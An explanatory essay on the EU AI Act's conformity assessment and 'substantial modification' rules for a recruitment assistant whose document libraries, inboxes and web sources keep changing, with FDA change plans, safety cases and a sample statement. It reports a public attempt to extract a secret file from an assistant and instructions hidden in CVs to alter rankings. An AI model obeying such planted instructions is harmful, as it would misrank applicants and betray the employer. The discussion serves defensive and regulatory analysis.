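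Counting the entries in an incident database doesn't solve this, partly because the database can list demonstrations alongside actual harm. Researchers in Gothenburg invented an eye disease called bixonimania and published fake papers about it, and several chatbots then described it as real. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) records this experiment in a database of AI incidents and hazards. The chatbots may not have retrieved the papers. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the team began publishing its material in early 2024, which left time for developers to include it in training data.

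Failed attacks usually go unreported too. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) is an exception. Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 messages, and none succeeded.

The attempts were not independent or typical, so the rule of three, which would otherwise put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.05% per message, does not apply. Some people sent many variations of one idea, and after about 500 messages the assistant wrote in its notes that it was probably part of a security exercise. At first it also read messages in batches, and obvious attacks early in a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious, so Irarrázaval switched to processing each message separately. An employer's assistant would usually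 read a hostile CV among ordinary applications, with no earlier attacks to warn it.

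## What a conformity assessment can certify

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use. At that point, many of the documents the system will read do not exist yet. The recruitment assistant needs an assessment because it sorts CVs, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as a high-risk use.

Responsibility lies with the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, a company that licenses a general-purpose AI system and builds a CV-ranking tool on it becomes the provider of that tool. If the employer built the recruitment assistant this way, it is both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a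 system. If the employer had bought the assistant, the vendor would have assessed it, probably on a sample library, and the employer's own library would have been a new snapshot from the first day.

### What the Act requires, and from when

These rules were due to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the Act, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws in Annex I.

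Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer that starts using its assistant in November 2027 could therefore replace its entire policy library by 2031 without ever carrying out a conformity assessment. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change of design as equivalent to a "substantial modification", so the meaning of that term also determines which older systems must comply.

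Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects "throughout their lifecycle". It sets no minimum score, and the provider chooses the measures and declares the results in the instructions for use. An assistant that was accurate on its test snapshot but makes far more errors a year later may therefore breach Article 15, even if the original test was sound.

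*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats shifts in input data as a matter of robustness. For example, a hospital's new X-ray machine may produce images in a format a model has not seen before. A new style of CV could cause a similar problem for the recruitment assistant. A separate paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 15* page covers attacks. It requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its weaknesses, such as an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV.

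Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release, so that they can tell whether the systems still comply. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Act originally required a template for this plan to be set out in a binding legal measure by February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced that measure with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the recruitment rules apply.

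Most providers of recruitment systems will assess their own compliance. Under the Act's internal procedure, the provider checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body, so a recruitment product that also sorted applicants by biometric traits might need one.

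The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. Under Article 44, certificates from outside bodies are valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and can be extended after reassessment. A provider that assesses its own system receives no certificate. It must keep its declaration up to date, but the declaration doesn't expire.

### Is a changed document store a substantial modification?

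Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same organisation continues to use it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. CERRE notes that general EU guidance on product rules does not require providers to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

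*Article 43* also has an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits an assistant that saves notes on recruiters' preferences better than one that reads a new policy page. But the definition of a substantial modification already excludes foreseen and planned changes for all systems, so a provider can plan for new documents whether or not its system learns.

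It is harder to say whether a new document is a change "to an AI system", but the Act's wording gives good reasons to think it isn't. The documents the assistant fetches fit the definition of input data, as does a recruiter's question, and nobody would call a new question a modification. A separate rule makes deployers responsible for keeping the input data they control relevant and sufficiently representative. Recital 128's examples of changes that call for reassessment are a new operating system and a new software architecture.

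Treating every document as part of the system could also make an applicant responsible for the next conformity assessment if their CV made the assistant unreliable. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this rule to cover applicants who only submit a CV.

The best argument on the other side is that a provider could avoid new assessments by moving its rules out of the software and into documents. Suppose the assistant's prompt contains the rule "reject applicants without a degree". If the employer deletes that sentence, it has clearly changed the system. Deleting a policy page that contains the same rule has the same effect on applicants if the assistant follows that page.

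The Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems offer some support for this argument. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats several AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one system, to prevent providers from splitting up a product to escape the rules. However, the support is only by analogy, because the guidelines concern whether a system is high-risk, and a policy library isn't an AI system.

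CERRE's main example closely resembles the recruitment assistant. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses the system to assess employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos from candidates. CERRE considers that these changes would likely be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them.

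It leaves four smaller changes open. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or adjust the scoring weights and shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings. The vendor might also replace the underlying model. Only adjusting the weights comes close to being purely a change of documents. CERRE notes that this can alter the system's risks even when the code and training data stay the same, and an employer could make the same adjustment by putting new weights on a policy page.

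In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses System A to estimate each patient's risk before an operation. System C monitors patients afterwards and uses a stricter alarm threshold for those System A rated high-risk. System A's provider recalibrates it on newer patient data, under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But System C's provider tested it with the old estimates, so System C may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

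System A's estimates affect System C much as web pages affect the recruitment assistant. The update to System A is probably not a substantial modification, and nobody has changed System C, but patients may still face a new risk. CERRE presents this as an unsolved problem for the Act and doesn't say which system would need a new assessment.

The table compares how the two interpretations would treat changes to the recruitment assistant.

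| Change | If documents are outside the system | If documents are part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant sends an ordinary CV | No modification | A foreseen change |
| Human resources corrects a policy page | No modification | Not substantial if the assessment planned for corrections |
| A new policy page changes the scoring weights | No modification | Substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance |
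| Staff connect a second document library | A change to the system, substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance | The same |
| The employer starts using the assistant for promotions | Probably substantial | The same |

The two interpretations lead to the same result when a new library is connected, because CERRE counts additional data sources as changes to the system itself. CERRE does not discuss new documents added to an existing source.

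The argument that documents lie outside the system seems stronger for the inbox and the web, because strangers make most of the changes there. Whether the policy library is part of the system should depend on what the employer does with it. Correcting a page is ordinary maintenance, but a page that replaces the scoring weights works like a software setting, and it would be reasonable to treat it as one. A court or regulator could still decide otherwise.

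Articles 15 and 72 apply whichever interpretation prevails. If documents lie outside the system, an assistant that gradually gets worse may never trigger a new assessment, but the provider still has to notice the problem and correct it. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. It also recommends exempting routine updates from the regime, to avoid discouraging improvements. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that exemption, gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, although CERRE describes the views as the author's own.

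### Guidelines and standards still to come

The Commission has announced guidelines on substantial modification and a voluntary template for monitoring, both listed in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. As of early December 2026, the guidelines on substantial modification do not appear to have been published. The draft guidelines released in May cover only classification (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

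Until then, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may be the closest model, because it defines a substantial modification similarly. Under that law's draft guidance, as CERRE describes it, the test is whether a software update creates new routes for attack or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. By that test, giving the recruitment assistant web access for the first time would probably be substantial, while adding a page to its policy library usually would not.

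Harmonised standards could eventually provide more detail, since the Act presumes that a system which follows them meets the requirements they cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026. The others were still in development, so an employer cannot yet look up how much its library may change before it must retest the assistant.

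The Act does explicitly tie one assessment to changes during use. Certain deployers, such as public bodies, must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and update that assessment if relevant elements change. A city council that uses an AI recruitment assistant might have to update this assessment after a major change to its hiring policy, even if the change did not require a new conformity assessment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is inviting comments on a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment until 15 January 2027.

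### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed method for approving changes before they happen. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to market a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices with AI software divides these plans into three parts, which an employer could adapt to its policy library.

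| Part of the plan | What the FDA recommends | Equivalent for the policy library |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific changes that the manufacturer can test and that keep the device within its intended use | Staff may correct, add or remove pages on subjects the library already covers |
| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining and testing, with pass marks and a procedure for releasing the update | Build the new index on a copy, run the saved questions, and replace the old index only if the assistant passes |
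| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with others, and how the protocol controls the risks | Check whether new pages could displace existing rules from the search results, and include questions that would reveal this |

The protocol is the most useful part for the employer because staff can use its pass mark to stop a faulty index from going live. A promise to "keep the library accurate" is too vague for them to test.

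The method works less well for the other document stores. The FDA's plans cover changes that a manufacturer makes and can test before release. The employer can likewise test a new library index before using it, but it can't run a full evaluation every time an application arrives or somebody edits a website. For those stores, the plan can only set rules for handling documents, such as which file types the assistant may open and which websites it may treat as trusted.

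The FDA also reviews each plan before a manufacturer can rely on it, whereas the employer would approve its own plan under the AI Act. CERRE observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of their initial assessment. An employer could try to exploit this by stating that "any document may change", so that every change would count as foreseen though none had been tested. CERRE responds that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but a provider that assesses itself also sets those limits.

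The hospital example shows another gap. System A's provider followed its plan and improved its own product, but System C may have become less reliable as a result. If the recruitment assistant's rankings feed into an interview-scheduling system, the employer's impact assessment should cover that system too.

### Safety cases updated during use

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which operators revise as they collect evidence from a running system. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier AI models in 2024.

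The operator writes down what each claim depends on, then monitors whether those assumptions still hold. Suppose the employer claims that the assistant applies current licence rules correctly. Its evidence is a test from October, and one assumption is that somebody has compared every page on licences with the law within the past six months. When a page becomes overdue, the employer marks the claim as unsupported and has recruiters decide the affected cases until somebody checks the page.

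A change control plan starts from the changes the provider expects to make, whereas a safety case starts from the claim somebody wants to rely on. The safety case therefore also covers changes that no plan can authorise in advance, such as a new law. It could have helped with Amazon's outdated wiki.

But operators can monitor only the assumptions they have thought of. If the employer never wrote down that two policy pages must not contradict each other, no alert will appear when they do. A long list of automatic checks can also make the argument look stronger than it is, especially if most of them measure whether staff completed a task rather than whether the assistant answered correctly.

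### A sample statement for the recruitment assistant

The declaration of conformity that the Act requires essentially states that the system complies, and it need not mention a document store. The employer could attach a more informative statement, such as the invented example below. The last column shows whether each clause states a fact, sets a condition, or only promises a process.

| Clause | Text | Kind |
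|---|---|---|
| 1. Snapshot | The employer tested version 3.2 of the assistant from 4 to 15 October 2027, using 1,240 policy documents, 600 invented applications and 3,100 saved web pages. It has kept copies of them all, and of the search index. | Fact |
| 2. Results | The assistant wrongly assessed 12 of the 600 applications (2.0%, with a 95% interval of 1.0% to 3.5%). It made no errors on the 60 applications with overseas diplomas (95% upper limit 5%). | Fact |
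| 3. Attacks | An adaptive attacker made 200 attempts in each of ten scenarios and raised a fictional applicant's rank in three of the scenarios. | Fact |
| 4. Scope | The error rates apply to cases like those in the test, on the tested snapshot. They do not predict error rates on later documents. | Condition |
| 5. Any document | By design, no text in an application or on a web page can add a step to the assistant's plan, provided the software, tools, permissions and source labels stay as recorded. Such text can still make a ranking wrong. | Condition |
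| 6. Permitted changes | Staff may correct, add or remove policy pages on existing subjects if the assistant then gives at most 8 wrong answers to 200 saved questions on the new index, before it goes live. New applications and changes to web pages need no approval. | Condition |
| 7. Other changes | This statement ceases to apply if the employer connects another document store, gives the assistant a new tool, replaces its model or uses it for promotions. | Condition |
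| 8. Monitoring | Recruiters will check ten randomly chosen answers each working day against the original documents and the law. If the error rate rises to 4%, a batch of 390 checks has about an 80% chance of revealing it, which takes about eight weeks. | Process |
| 9. Retesting | The employer will retest the assistant within five working days of a relevant change in the law, a serious error or a monitoring alarm. Recruiters will rank the affected applicants themselves until the assistant passes. | Process |
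| 10. Expiry | This statement expires on 15 October 2028. | Condition |

Clauses 1 to 3 will still be true in 2031 because they describe what happened in October 2027. That limits their value to someone who applies for a job in 2031. The 2.0% comes from invented applications, so the employer should add results from real ones when it has them.

Clause 4 may disappoint a buyer, but without it the statement would imply more than a test on one snapshot can support. Only Clause 5 makes a claim about every future application and web page. It deliberately excludes the policy library, which the assistant must follow, and it covers only the design, not the software's implementation of it.

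The pass mark in clause 6 shows why a statement should give numbers. If the true error rate on the saved questions is 2%, the assistant fails the check only about 2% of the time, so staff rarely hold back a sound index. But if the true rate has doubled to 4%, the assistant still passes about 60% of the time. The check will catch a badly built index but often miss a moderate decline. To catch more of these declines, the employer could add more questions or accept more false alarms, but the statement should let readers see the tradeoff.

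Clause 7 goes further than the Act requires. Some of the changes it lists might not be substantial modifications, but the October results would no longer describe the assistant after any of them. The employer depends on its supplier to tell it about a new model. The amended Article 25 requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs to comply, and the employer could use that agreement to require notice before the model changes.

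The one-year expiry date in clause 10 is a judgement rather than a calculation. The employer could improve on it by running the saved questions on copies of its library from the past few years. If many answers changed within six months, a year would be too long. Four years, the longest that an outside certificate for an Annex III system can last, would be hard to justify for a library that staff revise every month.

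### The objection to certifying a process

In clauses 8 and 9, the employer promises only to do certain things, and it could keep both promises even if the assistant performed poorly. Critics of quality management standards have long made a similar point, that a company could get a certificate for making concrete life jackets if it always followed its written procedures.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while an outside body, TÜV Rheinland, was approving its quality system. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. The company had deceived its auditors, which was easier because the audits concentrated on procedures and records.

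The same concern applies to the AI Act, because the only harmonised standard published by October 2026 covers the provider's organisation, and most providers of recruitment systems will assess themselves. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories similarly argue that the Act's most demanding duties for frontier models rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations.

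The main reply is that a product test can't replace the process. However strict the October test was, it couldn't include next year's documents. If regulators accepted only product results, the employer's only evidence about the following year would be an old score. Frequent retests would provide newer scores, but committing to run them is a promise about a process.

This is a good reason to certify a process as well as a product, but not to certify a process alone. The objection would be fair if the statement contained only clauses 8 and 9. Clause 2 gives readers a starting error rate, and clause 9 requires the employer to stop using the assistant for the affected applicants if it fails a retest. If the employer keeps its promises, a weak assistant can't remain in full use indefinitely, although it could misjudge applicants for weeks before an alarm.

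Somebody also has to check whether the employer keeps those promises. The employer could publish how many answers recruiters checked each quarter, how many were wrong, and how long each correction took. After the implant scandal, the EU required outside bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers. A regulator could similarly rerun the saved test on the saved snapshot, or send fictional applications to a test vacancy without telling the employer which ones they were.
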